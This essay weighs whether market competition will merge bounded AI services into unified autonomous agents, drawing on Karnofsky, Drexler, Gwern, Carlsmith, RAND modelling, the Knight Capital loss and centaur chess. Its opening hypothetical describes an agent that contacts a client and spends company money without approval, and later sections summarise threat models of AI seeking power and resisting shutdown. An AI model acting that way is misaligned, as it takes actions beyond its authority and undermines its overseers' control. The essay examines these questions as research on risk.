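# Will competition merge bounded AI services into unified autonomous agents?

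## Bounded services, unified agents and why the market's choice matters

People who study advanced AI disagree about what form businesses will end up using. Some expect competition to reward single systems that combine many abilities and act without waiting for human approval. Others expect specialised services, each with a limited task, to stay cheaper and more reliable. Arranging a business trip shows the difference.

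Suppose an employee in Manchester has to see a client in Lisbon next week. She could use a program that only advises. It searches flights and hotels, ranks them by price and arrival time, and shows her the list. She picks, pays and writes to the client herself.

Her company could instead run a chain of separate services. One extracts the dates from the client's email, another searches fares, another checks the chosen fare against the travel policy, and the last issues the ticket once her manager approves it. A component called an orchestrator has to divide the job, assign the parts and combine the results. Each hand-off from one component to the next can lose information. If the email mentions that the client's office closes at four, but the first service passes on only the dates, the fare search may well return a flight that lands at five.

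Or she could tell one AI agent to get her to the client in Lisbon. It reads her email and calendar, finds that a later flight costs half as much, and decides on its own to write to the client to move the meeting. It then buys the ticket on the company card and rebooks at two in the morning when the airline cancels.

### Tools, services and agents

A tool AI gives information or advice and leaves every action to a person. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined the term, according to LessWrong's wiki entry *Tool AI*. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. One of his complaints was that it had ignored tool AI, which he considered safer.

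His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes that route can change the settings and look at another. Karnofsky described the general pattern in two steps. A tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given the data it has, then summarises the calculation for a person, including the action's likely results and which other actions scored well. An agent does the same calculation, then executes the action. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can choose whether the program reports or acts. Karnofsky wrote that IBM's Watson, for example, could answer aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* or just list its candidate answers with their scores.

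Karnofsky thought this ought to be the default picture of very capable AI, since nearly all software already worked this way, though he was "not highly confident" that intelligence always splits into such steps. Some critics had already told him that people would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly and outrace other teams. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore the charity's theories of safe AI, so the right response was security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents. That may answer the charity, but it leaves open whether the race would happen.

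Each link in the company's chain is a bounded service. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* gives the usual definition of a service as a system that produces a limited result for a given task, using limited resources and within a limited time. The idea comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, whose *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) puts the limits on the task, not on the knowledge. A translation service might draw on psychology, history and chemistry, but it would still turn one text into another and stop. The Alignment Forum entry also counts some systems that learn by trial and error, if they work in separate episodes. A service can therefore be an "agent" in the loose sense programmers use.

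The system that books everything itself is a unified agent, meaning one AI system that plans and carries out many kinds of task towards a goal and chooses its own steps. The line between a unified agent and a service is blurry. The Lisbon agent finishes when the employee gets home, so its job has an end, as a service's does, and Drexler counts agents with a fixed task as services. He wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe general agents.

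### Three questions inside the word "merging"

Much of the confusion about bounded services and unified agents comes from treating three questions as one: how many abilities a system has, how long it pursues a goal, and whether a person must accept its output before it takes effect. A system that scores high on one need not score high on the others, though writers on both sides often speak as if it must.

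A self-driving car has a narrow set of abilities but acts without the passenger approving each turn. As the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith understands these cars, they combine route planning like that of Google Maps with short-term predictions about behaviour on the road. So the car contains something close to Karnofsky's own example of a tool, but it also carries out the plan.

A general chatbot without access to anyone's accounts is the reverse case. Drexler's update to his report, *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), lists the very wide range of services that a single language model (a system trained on large amounts of text) could already supply, including translation, summaries, medical answers and computer code. But the chatbot only produces text, and a person decides whether to take the medicine or run the code. Duration also varies independently. A spam filter does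 one small job for years, while the chatbot finishes an answer in seconds.

Drexler's list also shows why we need to specify what is being merged. Companies can merge abilities into one model and still sell them as separate services with separate limits. They can merge several models into one product with a single interface. Or they can merge control, so that one orchestrator directs everything with no person between the parts. Removing the manager's click from the Lisbon chain and letting the orchestrator choose which service to call next would give the company something very like a unified agent, even though no model had gained any ability.

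Human approval also comes in degrees. Karnofsky expected people to give a tool more autonomy over time, at least in collecting data, by dropping particular steps of human review once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. Approval can also be a formality, as when a manager clicks "accept" on every ticket within a second, which a program could do just as well. Carlsmith notes in a footnote that a human step that does not meaningfully constrain the whole system may not change how the system behaves.

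### Why the answer bears on AI risk

The market's choice matters to people worried about AI catastrophe because one of the main arguments for worrying includes a premise about which systems there will be incentives to build. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) gives the argument in six premises: (1) by 2070, it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful, that plan, and that understand their own position in the world; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive enough to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power over people on a large scale; (5) this will grow until humanity as a whole has lost control; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe, the permanent destruction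 of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the chance of all six being true at about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

Critics have mostly challenged the other premises. The philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts the argument, calls the second premise Incentives. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists doubts that such systems will be feasible by 2070, doubts about what "disempowerment" means, and doubts that a future without humans would be a catastrophe. He himself disputes the claim that AI agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. None of these objections concerns the Incentives premise, which a market of bounded services would weaken.

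Carlsmith defines the systems he has in mind by three properties, and the definitions decide what would count as evidence.

- **Advanced capabilities.** The system outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or business strategy, hacking and persuasion. It may consist of many smaller systems, so long as together they can automate the task more or less fully.
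- **Agentic planning.** The system has objectives, draws on some model of how the world works to plan how to reach them, and then carries the plan out.
- **Strategic awareness.** The models it plans with are good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. It could work out the consequences of getting more computing power, or of resisting an attempt to switch it off, roughly as well as a person could, and it uses the same knowledge in its plans.

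His standard example of agentic planning is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The Lisbon agent would presumably qualify. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, also qualifies, although it has no strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the board. Booking flights brings nobody much power, so the Lisbon agent is not frightening. The worry is about using the same arrangement for research or corporate strategy.

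Carlsmith's definition requires neither open-ended goals nor a single system. A system can count as a planner just for the duration of a task. Components that do not individually plan in his sense can do so together, as in his example of an automated chief executive made of specialised parts. A market full of separate models therefore does not by itself refute the Incentives premise. The premise is weaker if the parts stay unconnected, or if people make real decisions in the steps between them.

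### How strong are the incentives?

Carlsmith uses "incentive" broadly. If people will pay for tables, and the cheapest way to make a table uses flammable wood, he would say there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if every customer would prefer a fireproof one. Similarly, buyers may end up with agents they didn't ask for.

He puts the most weight on usefulness. Selling a product or running an experiment involves choosing actions by their likely results, often in new situations that allow little trial and error. A system that cannot do this will have limited uses. Even a system that only supplies information may need to plan which data to gather and which line of reasoning to follow. This weakens Karnofsky's argument somewhat, because a person can approve every output of a system that still does a great deal of planning internally.

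The available techniques may also favor unified agents. Most valuable tasks may have too little data to train a specialist, so the cheapest approach could be to train one general planner that knows roughly how the world works, then adapt it to each task. Training on text from the internet also makes it hard to keep a system ignorant of its strategic situation. Even a system trained only to predict text could come to make plans internally if it became sophisticated enough, and its designers might be unable to tell.

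Carlsmith does not think this settles the matter. Tasks such as translation or classifying proteins do not seem to need planning or strategic awareness, and perhaps most of the tasks behind advanced capabilities are the same. Specialisation also has benefits, as it does in a factory. Companies might choose other designs because agents are dangerous, or because of moral worries about creating systems whose interests matter. He also notes that the AI systems of his day mostly lacked planning, strategic awareness or both, which might be a clue to future demand. That last reason has weakened most since he wrote, because companies now sell agents that plan over many steps.

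Carlsmith's more durable doubt is about the inference that a machine will need some ability for a task because humans use it. He thinks the track record of such claims is "quite poor". Self-driving cars, for example, had little broad understanding of what is going on, though one might have expected driving to require it. He says he would take substantial comfort if strategically aware planners turned out not to be uniquely useful, so his estimate of the danger depends partly on an economic fact.

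For a long time there was little direct evidence on that fact. AI Impacts' *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?*, a wiki page by a research group that collects arguments on AI risk, was still a stub in July 2024, with one sentence saying that goal-seeking systems often look commercially desirable. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that economists had largely treated AI as a tool that firms add to production.

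RAND, the policy research organisation, has since used a growth model to simulate the economy from 2025 to 2045, comparing a world that embraces AI agents with one that limits AI to tools. The world with agents grew 3.8 percentage points faster a year on average and ended up nearly four times larger. (A steady gap of 3.8 points would make it only about twice as large after twenty years, so the average probably includes some periods or simulated runs with far faster growth.) RAND presents these as stylised scenarios, not predictions, and for the world with agents it assumes that people have already solved safety and alignment, meaning that the agents do what their makers intend. That assumption removes the main reason a buyer might hesitate, so the result better indicates how tempting agents could be than what firms will do.

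### The two predictions

Both sides expect somebody to build unified agents. They disagree about whether a company will lose business if it keeps its services separate and has people make the decisions between one service and the next.

Some people predict that competition will merge bounded services into unified agents. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer whose essay became the standard statement of this view, starts from the premise that customers want, for example, a trip booked rather than a good list of flights. Each pause for a person slows the work, and this disadvantage grows as the machines become faster and better than the person checking them. Regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, or stop it in some places, but on this view the competitive pressure to use them never goes away.

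Drexler predicts that most of the value of AI will come without merging services into unified agents. Buyers pay for particular results and care about their quality, reliability and cost, and no single result requires every ability at once. Engineers can test separate components, replace them and use them to check one another. Competition may well push firms and armies to hand over tactical decisions, the fast choices within a given plan. It gives them much less reason to hand over strategic decisions about long-term direction, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less, and people have time to judge the advice they get.

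## Gwern Branwen's argument that agents outcompete tools, tested on trading and chess

The first prediction comes from Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a reply to Karnofsky's case for tool AI. Gwern argues that a tool AI has two disadvantages against an agent. It is slower and less useful, because a person has to carry out or approve whatever it recommends. It will also be less intelligent, because a system that chooses its own data, computation and software learns better than one that only answers questions. Gwern thinks the second claim matters more, but the first is easier to test, since trading firms and chess players have spent decades deciding how much to leave to machines.

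### What a slow person costs

The economic claim rests on Amdahl's law, an engineering rule for how much faster a job gets when only part of it speeds up. Let *h* be the share of the original time that a person takes, and suppose a machine does the rest *k* times as fast as before. Then

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

Gwern's example is a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. However fast the program becomes, the firm can never decide more than twice as fast as it does now, which he calls "a crippling disadvantage". If the person takes a smaller share of the time, the ceiling is higher:

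| Person's share of the original time | Speed-up when the machine is 10 times faster | Speed-up when it is 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The pressure to remove the person also grows as the machine gets faster. If the firm whose overseer does half the job lets the machine take over that half too, at the same speed as the rest, the gain depends on how fast the machine is. If the machine is 10 times faster, the whole job goes from 1.8 times its original speed to 10 times, a gain of about 5.5-fold. If it is 100 times faster, the gain is about 50-fold. Gwern thinks gains this large can justify replacing a person with an AI that is worse in many other respects.

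The law describes a single job in which every step waits for the one before. A firm that cares about volume can hire more reviewers, or have one reviewer check yesterday's batch while the machine works on today's. It can also check only some of the decisions. If software picks out the riskiest tenth of the trading decisions for the overseer, average human time per decision falls from 50 per cent of the original decision time to 5 per cent, and a machine that is 100 times faster makes the whole process about 18 times faster instead of 2. The flagged decisions still have to wait, and the software has to be good at spotting them.

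Hiring more reviewers also has limits. Gwern points to the US drone programme, which grew so fast that the Air Force struggled to find and keep enough pilots to oversee the aircraft. The Pentagon had insisted that a person would always make the decision to fire. By 2019, he writes, its papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people would only audit afterwards.

Speed also has to matter for the task. A pension fund that rebalances its holdings once a quarter loses nothing if someone reviews the trades the same day.

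### When approval pays

Amdahl's law covers only the cost of having a person in the process. The benefit is that the person catches mistakes. A firm should have someone approve each output if

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of review and delay

Suppose a system gets 2 per cent of a company's payments wrong, a reviewer catches half of the mistakes, and each mistake costs $10,000. Requiring approval then saves an average of 2% × 0.5 × $10,000 = $100 per payment. If each review costs $30, including the wait, it is worth keeping. If the error rate falls to 0.2 per cent, approval saves only $10 per payment, and the company loses $20 on each review. So better AI weakens the case for approval even when payments aren't urgent.

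The share of errors that reviewers catch can also fall. Gwern expects people who rarely intervene to lose the skill, like drivers who follow GPS directions without thinking, and to check less as they come to trust the system. If the reviewer in the example catches one mistake in ten instead of one in two, approval saves $20 per payment even at the original 2 per cent error rate.

He also suggests that overseers may do net harm, citing airlines, where human error now causes most accidents and he thinks it is unclear whether pilots make flights safer on balance. The accident statistic is weaker evidence than it looks, because it omits the accidents pilots prevent, which would be their main contribution to safety.

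But companies tend to give a more reliable system bigger jobs, which raises the loss per error and so the value of approval. With an error rate of 0.2 per cent and a loss of $100,000 per mistake, approval is worth $100 again. So we should expect companies to drop approval first for frequent, reversible actions where mistakes are cheap, and to keep it longest for rare actions where mistakes are expensive. This is close to Drexler's distinction between tactical and strategic decisions.

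### Trading: the Knight Capital loss

High-frequency trading programs place orders within tiny fractions of a second, so nobody can approve each one. Gwern cites Knight Capital as a warning. The broker handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, and on 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, traced the loss to a program called SMARS in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). SMARS split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not test the function afterwards.

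In late July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the eight servers that ran SMARS. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, and a technician forgot to copy the code to the eighth server. When the market opened on 1 August, the setting switched on Power Peg on that server, which kept sending out small orders because it had no working counter to stop it. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

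People had chances to step in. From about 8 a.m. a Knight system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The firm's main risk monitor relied on somebody watching the screen, but it didn't display the limits that person was supposed to enforce, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw a huge position building up but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. The technology team then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

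Gwern thinks a loss like this is unsurprising, since a firm that can't keep many people in its trading process will be slow to understand what has gone wrong, and the details of the Knight case fit that explanation. But the controls the SEC said Knight lacked were mostly automatic. They included a check that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, and a cap on the whole firm's exposure that would block further orders. The SEC did not propose that a person approve each order. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, in its first case under a rule requiring such controls.

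One of the missing safeguards was human review, though. The SEC found that having a second technician check the installation could have prevented the loss. Knight had spread the installation over several days, so the check would have delayed nothing important. If it had cost $200 and caught half of such mistakes, it would have paid for itself even if the chance of a $460 million failure was about one in a million. Human approval was well worth requiring for changes to the trading software, even though it made no sense for individual orders.

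The case supports Gwern on approval. It is much weaker evidence about merging, because SMARS only routed orders, which is a bounded service, and Knight had taken people out of the process without giving the program any other ability. One detail favours closer integration. Another part of Knight's system had correctly recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this information to SMARS, so a failed hand-off between separate components contributed to the loss.

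### Chess: from partner to bystander

In advanced or centaur chess, a person and one or more programs play as a team, and Gwern describes how the person's part shrank. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s the programs did most of the playing, but even people who weren't grandmasters could add a lot by choosing among the moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, teams increasingly lost because the person had made a mistake, sometimes a misclick.

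A program has since taken over from people the job of choosing between chess engines, according to *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. The choice still matters because strong engines such as Stockfish and AlphaZero work on quite different principles and sometimes recommend different moves.

The resulting system has a single line of control over several separate engines, each of which can only play chess. Removing the human did not require merging the engines into one model.

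People still contribute before the game starts. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* features Wolff Morrow, a leading American player of chess by post or e-mail, and describes opening research as joint work between a person and an engine. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, a player describes a new twelfth move, inspired by human play, which the player had prepared well before meeting the reigning Russian correspondence champion. Correspondence players have days to think, so human slowness is not a handicap. However, both accounts come from people with a stake in the value of human preparation, and neither compares it with what an engine would have prepared alone.

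Chess is an easy test for Gwern's argument because the rules never change, the result is clear, and the worst possible mistake loses one game. By contrast, a person who approves a company's contracts may know things about the customer that no program has been given.

### Experiments on people and AI together

Outside chess, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results on such combinations from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by how widely the scores vary.

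On average, combinations of people and AI scored 0.64 above people working alone but 0.23 below whichever of the two did better alone. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI's own.

In more than 95 per cent of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so they are close to a direct test of human approval. Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from a single study that used the same set-up for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI got 73 per cent right, people got 55 per cent, and people with the AI's advice got 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI got 73 per cent, people got 81 per cent, and people with the AI's advice got 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that this difference arises because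 people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

The approval rule counts the errors that a reviewer catches but omits the correct answers that a reviewer spoils. In every 100 hotel reviews, people introduced four more errors than they fixed. If that is typical of a task, approval has negative value even before subtracting the reviewer's wages. On the birds, people fixed 17 more errors than they introduced.

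Most of the AI in those experiments was older, non-generative software. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. They had AI agents search for studies, screen them and extract the numbers, which gave 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53 and fell 0.35 short of the better performer. This shortfall has not gone away as AI has improved, and it looks larger than in the earlier analysis, although the margins of error overlap.

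The 2026 analysis has clear weaknesses. Only 171 of the 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and the shortfall depends entirely on those. Manual checks covered just 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. The comparison is also rather unfavorable to combinations, because it uses whichever of the person or the machine scored better, while a company has to choose between them before seeing the scores.

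A bigger problem with applying either analysis to a firm like Knight is that the experiments measure things like average accuracy, quality and speed. A bank may keep a person in the process to guard against one disastrous payment in a million, and an experiment with a few hundred decisions can't measure that protection.

People and AI seem to do better together when they handle different parts of a task. The 2026 data showed this pattern, though that finding is exploratory. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If the pattern holds, people may often be most useful doing a separate part of the job instead of approving the machine's part, although the machine would still be unsupervised within its own part.

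### Does the power to choose make a system more intelligent?

Gwern's second claim is that agents will also be better at prediction and analysis, the work that tools do, because learning itself involves decisions. A system has to decide which examples to study, how long to think about each one, when to look something up and how to design its own training. If it makes these choices well, it gets more out of the same data and computing power.

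He gives examples at each level. Within a single calculation, a neural network can choose which parts of the input to focus on (called attention), how many steps to take on a hard case, and when to use an external memory. During training, software can choose which examples come next and how strongly to adjust the network after each. Other software can search for a better network design. Outside the computer, a system can run experiments and observe the results.

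The benefit can be very large. Suppose a program has to find a material's melting point, which lies between 0 and 1,000 degrees. If it learns from tests at random temperatures, it needs on the order of 1,000 of them to get within about a degree. If it chooses each test, it can start at 500, see whether the material has melted, and halve the range every time, which takes about 10 tests. More generally, Gwern cites a result that for a simple problem of this kind, the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from order 1/ε to order log(1/ε).

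For some tasks, a passive learner may never see the examples it needs. A record of a robot arm's random movements will probably contain no successful grips, so the learner can't learn to grip from it. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then played against itself, reached positions that no human game had contained, and went from professional to superhuman strength.

This is good evidence that the best systems will make many choices internally, but much weaker evidence that they will act in the world without approval. A developer can let software pick the training examples for a translation model, then sell a model that translates one document and stops. Nearly every large language model now uses attention to choose which words to focus on, including chatbots that only write text for a person to read. If that makes a system an agent, then tools in Karnofsky's sense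 have been agents for years, and the argument doesn't threaten anything he cared about.

Gwern's argument is stronger where a system can learn only from the effects of its own actions. YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next. It switched to a method that learns from what viewers do after each recommendation, and the lead researcher called the change the largest improvement from a single launch in two years. Gwern even doubts that Google Maps, Karnofsky's favourite example of a tool, is only a tool. It changes traffic by sending drivers down particular roads, then receives data about the result, and Google presumably runs constant tests to increase its use. Google Maps is still rather narrow, but he concludes that its commercial setting may have made it a "secret agent", although nobody designed it as one.

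He also concedes that systems that learn to make all these choices are harder to build and can need far more computing power to train. Some parts need less data, but the system uses data to learn how to choose. He expects the advantage to outweigh these drawbacks eventually, as computers improve and tasks get harder.

### Can an agent always act as a tool?

Gwern gives a short proof that an agent can never be worse than a tool. An agent can do everything a tool can do, and it can also act. It does better than a tool when acting helps, and otherwise it can match the tool by only giving its answer. The proof rests on the fact that the best option in a set is at least as good as the best option in any part of that set.

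The mathematics is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, while buyers have to choose among the systems developers manage to build. For those systems, the conclusion follows only if the power to act has no drawbacks and the agent has learned when not to use it. Gwern states the second condition himself when he says the agent needs enough data to learn to stop acting where action is useless, and a long enough future to make its experiments worthwhile.

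A hypothetical shop receives 1,000 customer e-mails. A tool would draft replies, while an agent could also issue refunds. In 200 cases a refund is correct, and the agent saves $5 of staff time on each, or $1,000 in total. The other 800 customers need only a reply. If the agent wrongly refunds 1 per cent of them and each mistake costs $500, the shop loses $4,000. The agent then leaves the shop $3,000 worse off than the tool would, although according to the proof an agent can't be worse. Even before the shop pays for security, audits or insurance, the agent breaks even only if its rate of mistaken refunds falls to 0.25 per cent.

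The proof also leaves out the tool's user. A shop that buys the drafting tool also has an employee who can issue refunds and may remember that this customer tried the same trick last month. An agent can't necessarily do everything that a tool and an experienced person can do together, though it can for some tasks, such as chess. It evidently couldn't for the birds.

### Kokotajlo's support and Barak's forklift

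Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, has said that Gwern's essay shaped his views on this question more than anything else. He predicts that once people can build human-level AI agents, the agents will outcompete teams of people and tools in every important contest, including those for money and knowledge. He also expects some training methods to produce agents even when developers aren't trying to build them. He presented these as ideas he hadn't had time to turn into rigorous research.

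Another LessWrong post, *AGI isn't just a technology*, adds a pressure towards agency that Gwern leaves out. Setting sub-goals helps a system solve hard problems, because it can then break up a task and work backwards from the result. A system that chooses its own sub-goals is already some way towards being an agent.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak disagrees with Branwen about where the intelligence comes from, though he doesn't deny that companies will build useful agents or insist on keeping people in the loop. Developers train a large language model mostly by having it predict the next word in an enormous, fixed collection of text. For a model like GPT-3.5, he says, this stage took 99.9 per cent of the computation, and a little further training then turned the result into a chatbot. Nobody could train a model on that scale by having it act and wait for the consequences of each action.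 He therefore calls the large predictive model an "intelligence forklift", because it supplies most of the intelligence for whatever agent or tool a company builds on top of it.

Developers have since spent far more on training by trial and error, so the 99.9 per cent figure is probably out of date. Even so, Gwern's second claim is weaker because these systems learned much of what they know from passive prediction, which Gwern had expected to fall behind.

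Kokotajlo accepts that training a model to predict text mostly gives it intelligence without agency, but argues that people can easily turn such a model into an agent and that competition pushes them to do it. In the comments under *AGI isn't just a technology*, one reader complained that nobody had predicted how little agency language models would show. Another replied that within weeks, in June 2020, somebody had connected one to a computer's command line and tried to make it autonomous.

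Barak and Kokotajlo can both be right. When one expensive model already has most of the abilities, a company can cheaply package it as fifty bounded services or as one unified agent, and its choice would depend on the kind of costs that the approval rule measures.

### RAND's two worlds

The RAND simulation, which put growth 3.8 points a year higher with agents than with tools, is an attempt to price the difference for a whole economy. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, started from a standard growth model in which output depends on capital, labour and technology:

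output = capital^0.35 × (technology × labour)^0.65

In his Tool World, labour consists of human workers, and AI only helps human researchers improve the technology. In Agent World, labour also includes AI agents, each of which does the work of one to ten people. The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy buys, and from some point between 2026 and 2030 it can also start to grow faster as hardware gets cheaper.

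Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different assumptions. The economy grew by an average of 2.0 per cent a year in Tool World, barely above the 1.8 per cent without AI, and by 5.8 per cent in Agent World. A minority of runs with explosive growth pull up the Agent World average. The median gap between the two worlds was 2.6 percentage points, which over twenty years would make the agent economy only about two-thirds larger than the tool economy.

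The direction of the result follows from the set-up. The human population limits growth in Tool World, and agents remove that limit because Sytsma assumes that each one is at least as productive as a person and can fully replace one. He says this makes the gap unsurprising. Tool World still came out ahead in about 2 per cent of runs, when agents were inefficient and hardware was scarce. One reason may be that his equation for research in Agent World leaves out the boost that tools give to human researchers, so the agent economy lacks an advantage that the tool economy has.

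The size of the gap depends mostly on how many agents a given amount of hardware can run. Sytsma calls his range for this number highly speculative, and the top of the range is a thousand times the bottom. In his runs, growth hardly improved when agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, and it accelerated dramatically only when they made up more than 90 per cent. An economy that only partly adopted agents might therefore see little of the predicted gain.

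The model includes no rival firms or countries, so it can't show that users of agents would drive out users of tools. It also doesn't penalize errors. Sytsma estimates that, through 2045, safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's output for a society to prefer tools, depending on how cautious the society is. He considers that a fairly low bar if agents carry any real risk of catastrophe.

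Sytsma's two worlds also leave out the kind of system that won in trading and chess. His tools are narrow and assist people, and his agents are general and replace them, but a program like SMARS is narrow and replaces people. An economy of such programs might avoid much of the human bottleneck without a single unified agent. Sytsma expects the real future to lie between his two extremes, but he doesn't estimate how much of the 3.8 points such an economy would capture.

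## Eric Drexler's case for specialised services, and the objections to it

SMARS did one narrow job without human approval. With better testing, it would have fitted quite well into the economy Drexler describes, in which companies automate nearly everything but use many systems that each have a limited task. He wrote his report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, as a series of shared documents between 2016 and 2018. Parts of it answer the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) had drawn attention to the danger of a single machine that improves itself until nobody can control it.

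Drexler calls that machine an AGI agent. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly the ability to learn any intellectual task a person can. He uses the term for a single opaque system that keeps rewriting itself and pursues goals in the wider world. A system can act without human approval, as a self-driving car does, without being an AGI agent.

### How much of the dispute with Gwern is real?

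Drexler's target is so specific that he and Gwern disagree less than they seem to. YouTube's recommender, one of Gwern's best examples of the value of learning from one's own actions, picks a few videos for a viewer and then picks again. Drexler could count it as a service without changing his definition, although he warns that companies will use AI to make products more addictive.

Gwern and Drexler both draw on the same research on programs that search for better neural network designs. Gwern sees software becoming more intelligent by making choices, while Drexler sees a design service that developers run when they want a new network and don't have to sell with the network.

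Learning to do a job and doing it are separate in software, although they go together in people. A carmaker can collect data from every car it has sold, train a new version in one place, test it, and send it to the whole fleet. A fleet of *N* cars gathers experience *N* times as fast as one car, and each car bears only 1/*N* of the training cost. If engineers fix each new problem promptly, the chance that a particular car is the first to encounter it is also about 1/*N*. When Drexler wrote, Tesla was making roughly 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware, and a car that learned only from its own trips could hardly have competed with them.

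This is a strong commercial argument against agents that rewrite themselves while they work. It has little bearing on agents that a company trains centrally and then deploys with a goal and money to spend, and the main disagreement is about those.

### Why buyers might prefer services

Drexler starts from the premise that buyers pay for results, such as a safe drive home or a spacecraft design. He accepts that curiosity and long-standing ambitions will lead some people to build open-ended agents. But he thinks military and economic competition do not in themselves require such agents, because a service that does the job helps competitors just as much.

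No single task requires every ability, but customers will keep asking for new services, and providing them requires a general ability to add new skills. People who expect AGI agents tend to place that ability inside the agent, whereas Drexler places it in the development process, where some services interpret what customers want and others design, build, test and monitor new services. Together, these services can do anything a general agent could, so he calls them "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS).

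Drexler also argues that anyone trying to build an agent that improves itself would first need software that is good at developing AI. They could use that software immediately to make products, while building it into an autonomous agent would take extra work and produce nothing obvious to sell. This argument is persuasive for companies that sell products, but less so for governments or groups that want power more than revenue.

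**Optimisation.** Many writers on AI risk assume that the harder developers optimise a system, the more dangerous it becomes. Drexler argues that for a limited task the opposite is usually true. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, and a bus will never set a speed record. The same logic applies to software if developers train it to minimise something like

total cost = errors on the task + λ × computation used

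where λ is the price they put on computing. A translation system that spent some of its computation planning routes would raise the second term without lowering the first, so stronger optimisation would remove the route planning. Well-optimised components of this kind, he writes, would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

Drexler points out that developers could set λ above the real price of computing to squeeze out abilities they don't want. This is a useful safety measure, but competition works against it, since a rival who uses the market price will get a somewhat better system. The whole argument also applies only when the task is already limited. If a company trains a system to maximise its profits over the next ten years, hardly anything is off-task, and acquiring more money and computers certainly isn't. How often buyers will want to give systems unlimited tasks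 remains an open question.

**Division of labour.** Organisations divide up work and knowledge, which lets them do things no individual could. A chemical company needs people who know organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations, but these subjects depend little on one another, so its staff can learn them separately and at the same time. Drexler thinks there would be little benefit in merging the staff's daily work, even if one mind could hold it all. Somebody has to coordinate them, but the coordinator's knowledge overlaps only slightly with theirs.

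Drexler also argues that components trained for their own purposes will be more robust. Children rarely chase balls into the road, so a system trained only on driving may handle it badly. They often chase balls in playgrounds, so a separate component that has learned how people behave in general could warn the car. But the example also supports the other side. It shows that knowledge from one setting is valuable in another, which is also a reason to train one model on everything.

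His evidence from machine translation has a similar limitation. In 2017 researchers built a translation model containing thousands of small networks, called experts, and a managing component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. This let them make the model up to 1,000 times larger with little extra computation per sentence. The researchers didn't assign specialities, but during training the experts came to handle different features of meaning and grammar. So specialisation is efficient even on a task that looks indivisible. But all the experts belonged to one model, and no customer could buy one separately or easily find out what it did. So competition can favour division of labour inside a system without favouring separate services.

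Drexler's argument that separate AI systems can check one another may be the part of his case that holds up best. A company can ask several systems for competing proposals and have others look for flaws, but this works only if the checkers are reasonably independent of what they check. A firm that relies on one agent for everything has no separate system to check that agent's work.

### A map of tasks

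Drexler explains how thousands of services could behave like one capable system by imagining a map on which every point is a task and similar tasks lie close together. Services cover the map like tiles, and broader services are larger tiles. When a request comes in, software works out where it lies on the map and calls the service that covers that point.

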